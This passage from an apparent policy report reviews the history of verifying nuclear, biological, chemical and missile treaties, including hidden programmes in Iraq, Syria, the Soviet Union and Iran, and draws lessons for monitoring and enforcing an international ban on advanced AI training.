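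Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program. The Security Council gave inspectors access to any site, person or document, and they used surprise visits, swabs that picked up traces of uranium, and tips from foreign intelligence services. Iraq still hid what it could, and it gave details of an attempt to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel only in 1995, after the official who had run its weapons programs defected. The Council had allowed 45 days to destroy or remove the forbidden material and equipment, but the job took until early 1994.

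Libya's program was smaller but lasted longer. For about two decades from the early 1980s, the government imported nuclear material and equipment without reporting them. In the later years, the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer, sold it a bomb design and agreed to supply parts for 10,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Libya had tested only a handful of centrifuges when it gave up. British and American intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Libyan officials were already negotiating with London and Washington, and they renounced the program that December. The IAEA learned of the program at about the same time as the public.

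Syria built a reactor at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert. Satellites photographed it from 2001 onward, but extra walls and roof sections disguised its shape, and outsiders did not recognize it. Israeli intelligence later identified it, reportedly from photographs copied from a Syrian official's computer, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. The IAEA did not receive this information until April 2008, according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). By then Syria had cleared the site and buried the remains. In a 2011 report under the same title, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, with a thermal power of about 25 megawatts or more. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of that type and size makes about 7 kg of plutonium in a year of steady running, a little under one significant quantity.

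Confirmation that Syria had been building a reactor came only in September 2026, and it depended on a change of government. Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities told the IAEA about a hidden uranium store in a letter of July 17, 2026, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). The uranium amounted to more than seven significant quantities. Inspectors also established that Syria had had an undeclared plant for making the fuel. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been nearly complete and well suited to producing bomb material (Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026)).

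Routine inspections missed all three programs, but none of the three countries got a bomb. The treaty probably deserves little credit for that. Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and Iraq might well have succeeded in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait and lost a war. The programs were also slow, which left plenty of time for a defector, a war or a lucky find to expose or stop them. After ten years, Iraq was still several years away from having large amounts of bomb material.

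Inspectors caught North Korea on their own in 1992, when they found evidence that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea had given them some material to examine, whereas Syria had declared nothing at Dair Alzour.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declarations were correct. After Iraq, the IAEA also tried to check whether they were complete. It began using satellite images, trade data, published research and other countries' intelligence, and took swabs inside declared plants to look for traces of undeclared work. It also began asking for the designs of new plants earlier. The old rules let a state withhold a plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, but since 1992 the IAEA has asked for the design as soon as the state decides to build.

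Other measures needed states' consent, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on far more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, related manufacturing and exports of specialized equipment, and must let inspectors into nuclear-related places beyond the declared plants. Baute believes that with such powers inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That seems plausible for buildings next to ones they were already visiting. He is less specific about Iraq's remote sites, where inspectors would have needed some clue before they could ask to visit.

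The protocol has exposed some small violations. South Korea disclosed in 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. That was less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity.

The Additional Protocol's main weakness is that states can decline to sign it, as Syria did under Assad. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For the rest, it could confirm that the declared material was in peaceful use but had not ruled out secret work.

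Nobody knows how likely the improved system would be to find a hidden plant. The 90% figure comes from sampling a known stock, and no equivalent figure exists for searching a whole country. NTI lists how to measure this likelihood among the agency's unsolved problems. Without such a figure, a government can't use the deterrence condition to judge whether inspections are good enough, so it relies on its opinion of the other side.

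Iraq also shows what can happen when inspections stop. The country had no inspectors from late 1998 to late 2002, and Baute recalls that people then took even the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value. When inspectors returned, they carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. On March 7, 2003, they reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, though they asked for more time to finish. This didn't persuade the United States government, which had already made up its mind. The United States invaded later that month and found no revived nuclear program.

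### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five of these as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991.

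The gap between the number of nuclear-armed states Kennedy warned of and today's nine overstates what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban when he gave his number, so he had a reason to stress the danger, and more countries have always been able to build a bomb than have wanted one. Countries that had already decided against a bomb had the least to lose by signing, so the low rate of bomb-building among members is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

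Alliances account for much of the restraint. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which gave them less reason to build their own. The promise also gave Washington leverage. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Both had ratified the NPT by 1975, but the American threat to withdraw support did more than the treaty to make them back down.

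The treaty probably mattered more for countries without a protector. Sweden and Switzerland both seriously considered building a bomb, and both gave up the option under an agreement that also bound their neighbors and opened them to inspection. Even among American allies, safeguards made cheating harder to hide, and a broken promise gave Washington a clear reason to act. It is hard to say how many more countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty.

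Deterrence limited the harm when the NPT failed to stop a country from building nuclear weapons. The existing nuclear powers could still destroy a country that had just built a few bombs, so they had no urgent reason to abandon the treaty. The NPT has survived four nuclear arsenals outside its rules partly because none of them left other countries defenseless, whereas a secretly built superintelligence might.

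### Three inspections a year or seven

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban spent years arguing about how small an explosion they could detect. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere or the ocean, but an underground test looks much like a small earthquake on a seismometer. In the early 1960s, the US government held that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons (The Harvard Crimson). The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. To check for hidden tests, the US wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government suspected that they would be spies.

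An informal halt to testing had already begun in 1958 while the two sides negotiated, and it lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing troubled the talks throughout, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023).

The two sides then moved closer on the number of inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet Union had proposed three a year, while the United States suggested 20 (TIME). The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in late 1961, but around the end of 1962 it indicated that it would accept two or three. Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the United States had already come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven. In April, Britain and the United States reportedly suggested 30 inspections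 over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*), but the Soviet Union did not accept.

As a rough illustration, suppose seismometers record 50 ambiguous tremors a year in the Soviet Union, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven inspections would have a 14% chance of visiting the right site, and three would have a 6% chance. If five of the tremors were tests, the chances of catching at least one would rise to 55% and 28%. But if better instruments cut the ambiguous tremors from 50 to 20, three inspections would have a 15% chance of finding a single test, slightly better than seven had before. That improvement would not have required admitting more foreign inspectors. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary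 of Print Volume VII*.

The negotiators eventually limited the 1963 treaty to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Because it left out underground tests, it needed no inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The treaty largely ended the fallout from superpower testing, but the tests continued. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions in history took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground. Negotiators of an AI ban could likewise make it easy to verify by exempting whatever they can't monitor, but development could then continue there.

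### Which undetected tests would matter

In 1996 negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which would ban nuclear tests of any size. It has still not entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because senators feared that small or concealed tests would escape detection (Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019)). Its monitoring network went ahead anyway, with more than 300 stations that monitor tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

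*The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a report from the US National Research Council, found that the test ban's monitoring network could by then detect underground explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world, unless they were muffled. Setting off the bomb in a large enough salt cavity could in theory make the signal up to 70 times weaker, so a one-kiloton test might look like one of about 14 tons. But the violator would have to dig the cavity unnoticed and keep radioactive gas from leaking out afterwards.

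Some nuclear tests will always be too small to detect, so the useful question is what a country could learn from them. The National Research Council restated a 2002 panel's answer. Countries with little testing experience are much less likely to succeed in hiding a significant test. Very small tests might help them prepare a future program, but would not let them master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing. Russia and China could hide more and learn more, but they already had large arsenals, so this would add little to the danger they posed. A newcomer that wanted modern thermonuclear weapons would need tests of several kilotons to trust its designs, and monitors would probably detect those even if the country tried to hide them. In effect, the largest test a country could hide was too small to change the military balance.

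The test-ban debate's most useful idea for designing an AI ban is that inspectors would not need to find every illegal training run if the largest one they could miss was too small to matter. For AI, however, neither the largest run that could escape detection nor the smallest that would matter is well measured, and nobody has agreed on a quantity of chips comparable to the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards.

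Even for nuclear tests, the technical judgment did not end the political dispute. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber 2012), a reply published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, shows that defense experts still disagreed. Because the treaty forbids even the smallest nuclear explosion, a government can always suspect its rival of conducting tests too small to detect. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably doing so. Such tests may not matter militarily, but a party that believes it alone is obeying the ban can still lose patience with it. Setting the legal limit at the level monitors can detect would remove that grievance, but it would also allow every party to conduct small tests.

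### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The first country to build nuclear weapons did not gain lasting dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and it did not use those four years to stop the Soviet program by force. One more nuclear state is a setback but not a decisive one, so a world with nine of them can count as a partial success for the NPT. Violations of an AI ban would be similarly tolerable only if a violator's lead turned out to be temporary or modest.

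The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also does not shrink each year. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still set the significant quantity at 8 kg, 45 years after experts proposed it. Skilled designers can use less, but in Cochran's estimates a low-skill 20-kiloton bomb needs only twice as much plutonium as a high-skill one. For AI, better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, so a significant quantity for chips would have to be lowered regularly.

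Advances in enrichment technology have made secret plants easier to hide. Cochran quotes an estimate by Marvin Miller that modern centrifuges can make one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year in about 500 square meters, using less than 100 kilowatts. Iraq's electromagnets needed far more room and power. A bomb still takes as much uranium as before, but because the plants can be smaller, the IAEA had to rely more on particle swabs and on tracking the trade in parts. With AI, both the size of the facility and the amount of computing power needed could shrink.

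The nuclear record is most reassuring about slow violators. Iraq, Libya and Syria each worked for six to twenty years without producing a bomb, and outsiders discovered all three programs in that time. A government that already had the chips and the staff might need only a year or two to train a forbidden AI system. It could also copy the trained system onto other machines within hours, whereas each new bomb needs its own plutonium.

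## What happened under the biological and chemical weapons bans

Unlike the nuclear treaty, which has had inspectors from the beginning, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has never had any. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The convention does not list forbidden germs, and a state may hold any microbe or toxin in types and amounts that it can justify by a peaceful purpose, so a freezer of anthrax is legal for testing vaccines but not for filling bombs.

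Britain's original draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). The Soviet Union disliked foreign inspectors, as the test-ban talks had shown. The United States had less need for inspections because President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and three other countries can each veto any action.

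### The Soviet program

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons program that dated from 1928. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Estimates of the program's peak staff run as high as 65,000. Seven or eight standby plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological weapons within a year of an order. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents.

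*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) traces the Soviet decision to violate the biological weapons ban largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science lagged badly, and apparently concluded that he would get it only by promising weapons. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing program and had to defend it against officers who saw no use for biological weapons when the country had a growing nuclear arsenal. Much of the gain from cheating therefore went to particular people and institutions. An outsider who weighed only the costs and benefits to the Soviet Union as a whole might have predicted that it would comply. AI laboratories and the ministries that fund them would have similar reasons to continue a banned project.

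Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had stopped. The secret police told weapons scientists that the American program continued, and a Soviet delegation that toured a former American weapons site in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. Until mid-1971, American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the program was still running. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision. Even so, the lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which was complying but had no convincing way to show it.

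The first public clue came from an accident in April 1979, when maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter and anthrax spores drifted over part of the city. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany printed the first rumors that October. American analysts went back to their satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and kept foreign investigators out.

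Many scientists doubted the American account. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, told the Senate in 1989 that it supported the Soviet explanation. He had some reason to distrust American intelligence agencies, which had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators never substantiated that charge. Other scientists pointed out that the spores could have escaped from defensive research, which the BWC permits. Meselson changed his mind after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993. In 1994, 15 years after the accident, his team's paper *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

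Outsiders learned the scale of the program only from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected in 1992. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a secret protest. Soviet papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that ministers debated how much to admit and decided to go on lying. Western leaders and officials raised the matter as many as 15 times by July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the program, repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories. The talks on access collapsed in 1996, and the three main sites were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

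The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that a large secret project may go many years without being exposed by a defector. The program ran for about 17 years after 1972 before the first scientist defected. If its staff averaged between 30,000 and 60,000, that is one defection for every 500,000 to 1 million person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 0.5% chance of producing a defector in two years.

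The rate for AI would probably be much higher. Soviet citizens could not travel freely, and most of the program's staff knew only their own part of it. AI researchers change employers often and have friends abroad, but a government could restrict their movements too. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list whistleblowers among ten ways to detect violations, but warn that a determined state could stop staff from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a partial remedy. They also list remote sensing and energy monitoring, which should work better on a data center than on a Biopreparat institute that looked like a vaccine plant.

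### Why the treaty outlived its largest violation

No country left the BWC over the Soviet program, either when the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating it in 1980 or when Yeltsin confirmed the violations. One reason is that the weapons gave the Soviet Union little advantage. Its bombs and sprayers could not reach any American state except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. Western Europe and China were within range, but an attack on a NATO country would have risked nuclear retaliation.

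I think Nixon's earlier decision to give up biological weapons matters at least as much. The United States gave them up before there was a treaty, regardless of what the Soviet Union did, because its government thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. Leaving the BWC would only have let it rebuild weapons it did not want. An AI ban could not count on this, because its leading parties would probably be giving up something they valued on condition that their rivals did the same. Proof of cheating would mean that condition was no longer met.

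Uncertainty about the facts helps explain the response in the 1980s, when a government that preferred to stay in the treaty could point to the scientists who doubted the American account. It does not explain why the British and American governments still protested only in private from late 1989, when they had Pasechnik's testimony. The Cold War was ending and Germany was about to reunify, and President Bush and Margaret Thatcher put other requests to Gorbachev ahead of an honest account of his germ weapons. Bush did not raise the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta that December.

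The treaty also had no procedure that would have forced its members to decide whether a country had violated it. Their only recourse was to complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No country filed such a complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's draft resolution, with two votes in favor, three against and ten abstentions. Vague procedures can preserve a treaty by letting members avoid confrontation, but they also shield violators from it.

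The BWC's survival is a poor measure of whether it worked. In this report's terms, the treaty failed technically but not politically. The Soviet Union, its second most powerful member, built the largest germ weapons program in history while most other members, as far as anyone knows, complied. A secret AI project that ran undisturbed for 17 years would almost certainly defeat the purpose of an AI ban, even if many countries remained in the treaty.

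The BWC did better elsewhere. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, built biological weapons in the 1980s, and South Africa, a full member, ran a secret program. Even so, the weapons never became widespread, though many commentators had feared they would. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty a major part of the credit, but the weapons' limited military value surely helped too. As with the nuclear treaty, a few violators did not leave the other members defenseless.

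### The attempt to add inspections

In 1995, with the Soviet and Iraqi programs exposed, BWC members began negotiating a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks ended.

American officials argued that the draft protocol would not catch cheaters, because a small germ weapons plant is easy to hide or pass off as something else. They also argued that site visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefense work. European governments conceded that the protocol could not prove compliance but thought it would make cheating riskier and give members a basis for asking questions. Iran and several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, but Western exporters refused. Daley blames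 the failure on the disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefense and exports, as well as on the technology.

The American objection had some merit. If the protocol had raised the chance of detecting a secret program from 5% to 20%, then by the deterrence condition it would have deterred a state whose gain from undetected cheating was up to a quarter of its loss if caught, compared with a nineteenth before. A state with more to gain would have gone ahead anyway. But the rejection did not lead to a stronger protocol, and 25 years later the BWC still has no inspections. An AI treaty that left verification to a later agreement could easily end up without it too, since the companies and agencies with secrets to protect would still be there.

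In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. In September 2025 President Trump surprised the group by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." The US government published no details. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, American officials submitted no working paper to the December meetings and held a lunchtime event instead. The senior official there suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end, without connecting it to AI.

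Other proposals are similarly modest. SIPRI (2026) sees a role for AI in laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, found both enthusiasm and strong skepticism among specialists, but none who believed AI could fill the verification gap by itself. AI can sort through records faster than people can, but it still needs records from the places a violator wants to hide.

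By the end of the working group's ninth session in August 2026, members had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events. The text still in dispute covered some of the hardest questions. American delegates queried references to "legally-binding" verification measures, and Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as still deeply contested. The Italian ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the whole process risked "imploding." On verification, the draft mainly proposes another working group to discuss possible measures, so even complete agreement would not create an inspectorate.

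The tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, and was due to end on December 11. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message on the first day that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### The chemical weapons ban and Syria

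The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, has nearly everything the BWC lacks.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual reports that many members skip | Mandatory, covering weapons, former weapons plants and much of the chemical industry |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| Response to suspicion | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council | Challenge inspection of any site in a member state |
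| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all of it. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of 2012 by years, and the United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023. The treaty easily survived these delays because inspectors could watch the stocks shrink and nobody thought either country was using the extra time to gain an advantage. An AI ban could probably tolerate slow dismantling of declared data centers for the same reason.

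Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied it. Any CWC member could have demanded a challenge inspection in Russia, and the OPCW's governing council could have stopped it only by a three-quarters vote. No country has ever demanded one. The accuser has to choose a site, and the accused has several days to clean it before inspectors get past the perimeter. A clean result would then embarrass the accuser. The right to inspect any site may deter less than it seems to if governments are afraid to use it. An AI ban might do better by making short-notice visits routine, so that requesting one would not amount to an accusation.

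Syria tested the CWC more severely. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and contractors abroad finished destroying them by early 2016. Meanwhile OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. They also attacked several towns with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that no treaty could remove from the country. In 2021 the CWC's members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights.

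As with Syria's reactor, inspectors got better access only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let them in. In 2025 the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 sites that might have been involved in the chemical weapons program, though Assad had declared fewer than 30.

The Syrian case shows that destroying a high percentage of a stockpile can still leave a dangerous amount. If Assad had kept back an amount equal to 1% of what he declared, he would have had 13 tonnes, enough for many attacks like the one at Khan Shaykhun. Similarly, a country that owned a million H100s and declared 99% of them would have 10,000 undeclared chips, which could reach a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. For a ban with a low cap, the number of hidden chips therefore matters far more than the share that inspectors have found.

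Some differences between chemical weapons and chips would make noncompliance with an AI ban easier to tolerate, and others would make it harder. A state that has given up its sarin can make more from fairly common ingredients, whereas very few companies can make advanced chips. But sarin deteriorates in storage, while a hidden stock of chips can do more each year as training methods improve, at least until the chips wear out. The violations in Syria also gave other governments little reason to leave the CWC, because Assad's sarin mainly endangered Syrians and no major power needed nerve gas to defend itself against him.

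### Aum Shinrikyo

The best evidence on small private violators comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. In the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, more in Russia, and assets that some estimates put at $1 billion. It recruited chemists, physicians and biologists, and from about 1990 it tried to make weapons of mass destruction.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons work failed. Members tried to make botulinum toxin and sprayed the product from vehicles, apparently without harming anyone. In 1993 they released anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The Soviet program suggests why the group's money and scientists were not enough. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, found that making useful biological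 weapons takes practical skills that people gain through experience, and that recipes and equipment cannot replace those skills.

Aum had somewhat more success with chemical weapons. It built a plant designed to make 70 tonnes of sarin, but the plant leaked and broke down, and the sect never produced more than some tens of kilograms, less than a thousandth of the target. That was still enough to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. On March 20, 1995, members punctured plastic bags of impure, hastily made sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died and thousands went to hospital. A purer batch and a better way of spreading it could have killed many more.

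The police had plenty of warning. Neighbors complained about fumes from Aum's compound in the summer of 1994, investigators found traces of sarin by-products in the soil that autumn, and a newspaper reported this on New Year's Day 1995. The police hesitated, partly because Aum was a legally protected religious organization and making sarin was not yet a specific crime in Japan. They planned a raid for March 22, but Aum learned that a raid was coming and attacked the subway two days before that date. An AI ban would need national laws that let police act quickly on such clues, and inspectors should expect a group to use whatever it has if it knows it is about to lose its equipment.

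Aum could have bought enough computing power to break a low training cap many times over. At the 2025 price given earlier, 1,000 H100s would have cost about 3% of $1 billion. Skill would have been the harder part, as it was with biological weapons. But Aum had to build and run its own chemical plant, whereas a group training an AI system could start from free models and published code and get expert help from existing AI systems. Aum's failures therefore probably make a private AI project look harder than it would be.

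Partial success also matters less in AI. A bad batch of sarin can kill people, but a training run that falls far short of its goal would probably produce something like the models that already exist. The sect's attacks also did not weaken the weapons bans. Japan prosecuted the members, outlawed sarin within weeks and ratified the CWC that September. Governments can punish private violators without accusing one another, so such groups are less of a political threat to a treaty than governments that cheat, unless people suspect that a government was protecting them.

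## What states did when others refused to join, were caught cheating or left

No country left the bans on biological and chemical weapons because another had cheated, but few governments thought they needed those weapons. Nuclear weapons and missiles are a harder test of whether a treaty can survive violations and withdrawals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) survived North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. A missile treaty between the United States and Russia ended in 2019 after Russia deployed one banned type of missile. Iran has stayed in the NPT through sanctions, a nuclear deal and two rounds of bombing, but inspectors can no longer account for its uranium.

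### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. The inspectors soon found a discrepancy in its plutonium declaration, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the treaty. The NPT requires a departing state to give three months' notice and to name the "extraordinary events" that justify its decision. One day before the notice period ended, North Korea suspended its withdrawal.

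The United States considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon in 1994, but settled for a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over a secret enrichment program, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the required notice period in 1993.

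The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea until October 2006, when the country tested its first nuclear bomb, three years and nine months after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2017 North Korea had tested six bombs, and outside analysts now estimate that it has around 50 warheads.

No other country followed North Korea out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. Japan and South Korea had the most reason to reconsider their membership, and both have the industry to build nuclear weapons. But the United States could reinforce its promise to defend them without breaking the treaty. That restraint may not last, since polls in South Korea now regularly find that about 70% of the public wants the country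 to have its own nuclear weapons.

### The missile treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and Russia inherited the Soviet Union's obligations. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, and each side then relied on satellites and other intelligence.

According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. It first flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, as the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A violator of an AI ban could similarly divide forbidden work into steps that each looked permissible.

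The United States made its accusation public in July 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. Over the next few years, the United States pursued diplomacy, sanctioned Russian manufacturers, and researched a similar missile. The treaty permitted this research as long as the missile was not flight-tested. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on August 2, and 16 days later the United States tested a land-based missile that the treaty would have banned.

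The violation had done little military harm. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest American officer, told the Senate in 2017 that the missile gave Russia no advantage in Europe. The United States could already reach the same targets with legal missiles on ships and aircraft. But the main benefit of the treaty to the United States was Russian restraint, which it was no longer getting. China, which had never joined, had built a large force of the missiles that the United States had given up, and American officials cited this as a second reason to leave. A treaty can therefore fail politically over a violation that would pass Nitze's test of military significance, especially when restraint already puts its members at a disadvantage against a powerful country outside it.

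### Iran

An Iranian exile group exposed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. The Security Council imposed sanctions in stages from 2006, and Western leaders revealed another secret site, inside a mountain near Qom, in 2009. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and admit inspectors to more of its nuclear industry, in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

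In 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, the day inspectors had planned to visit the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the attack. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). A second war began on February 28, 2026, with strikes that killed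 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities were hit again during that war (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

As of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025. In the previous quarter they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, 440.9 kg, dates from June 13, 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By mid-November inspectors had missed 17 monthly checks of it. They also did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

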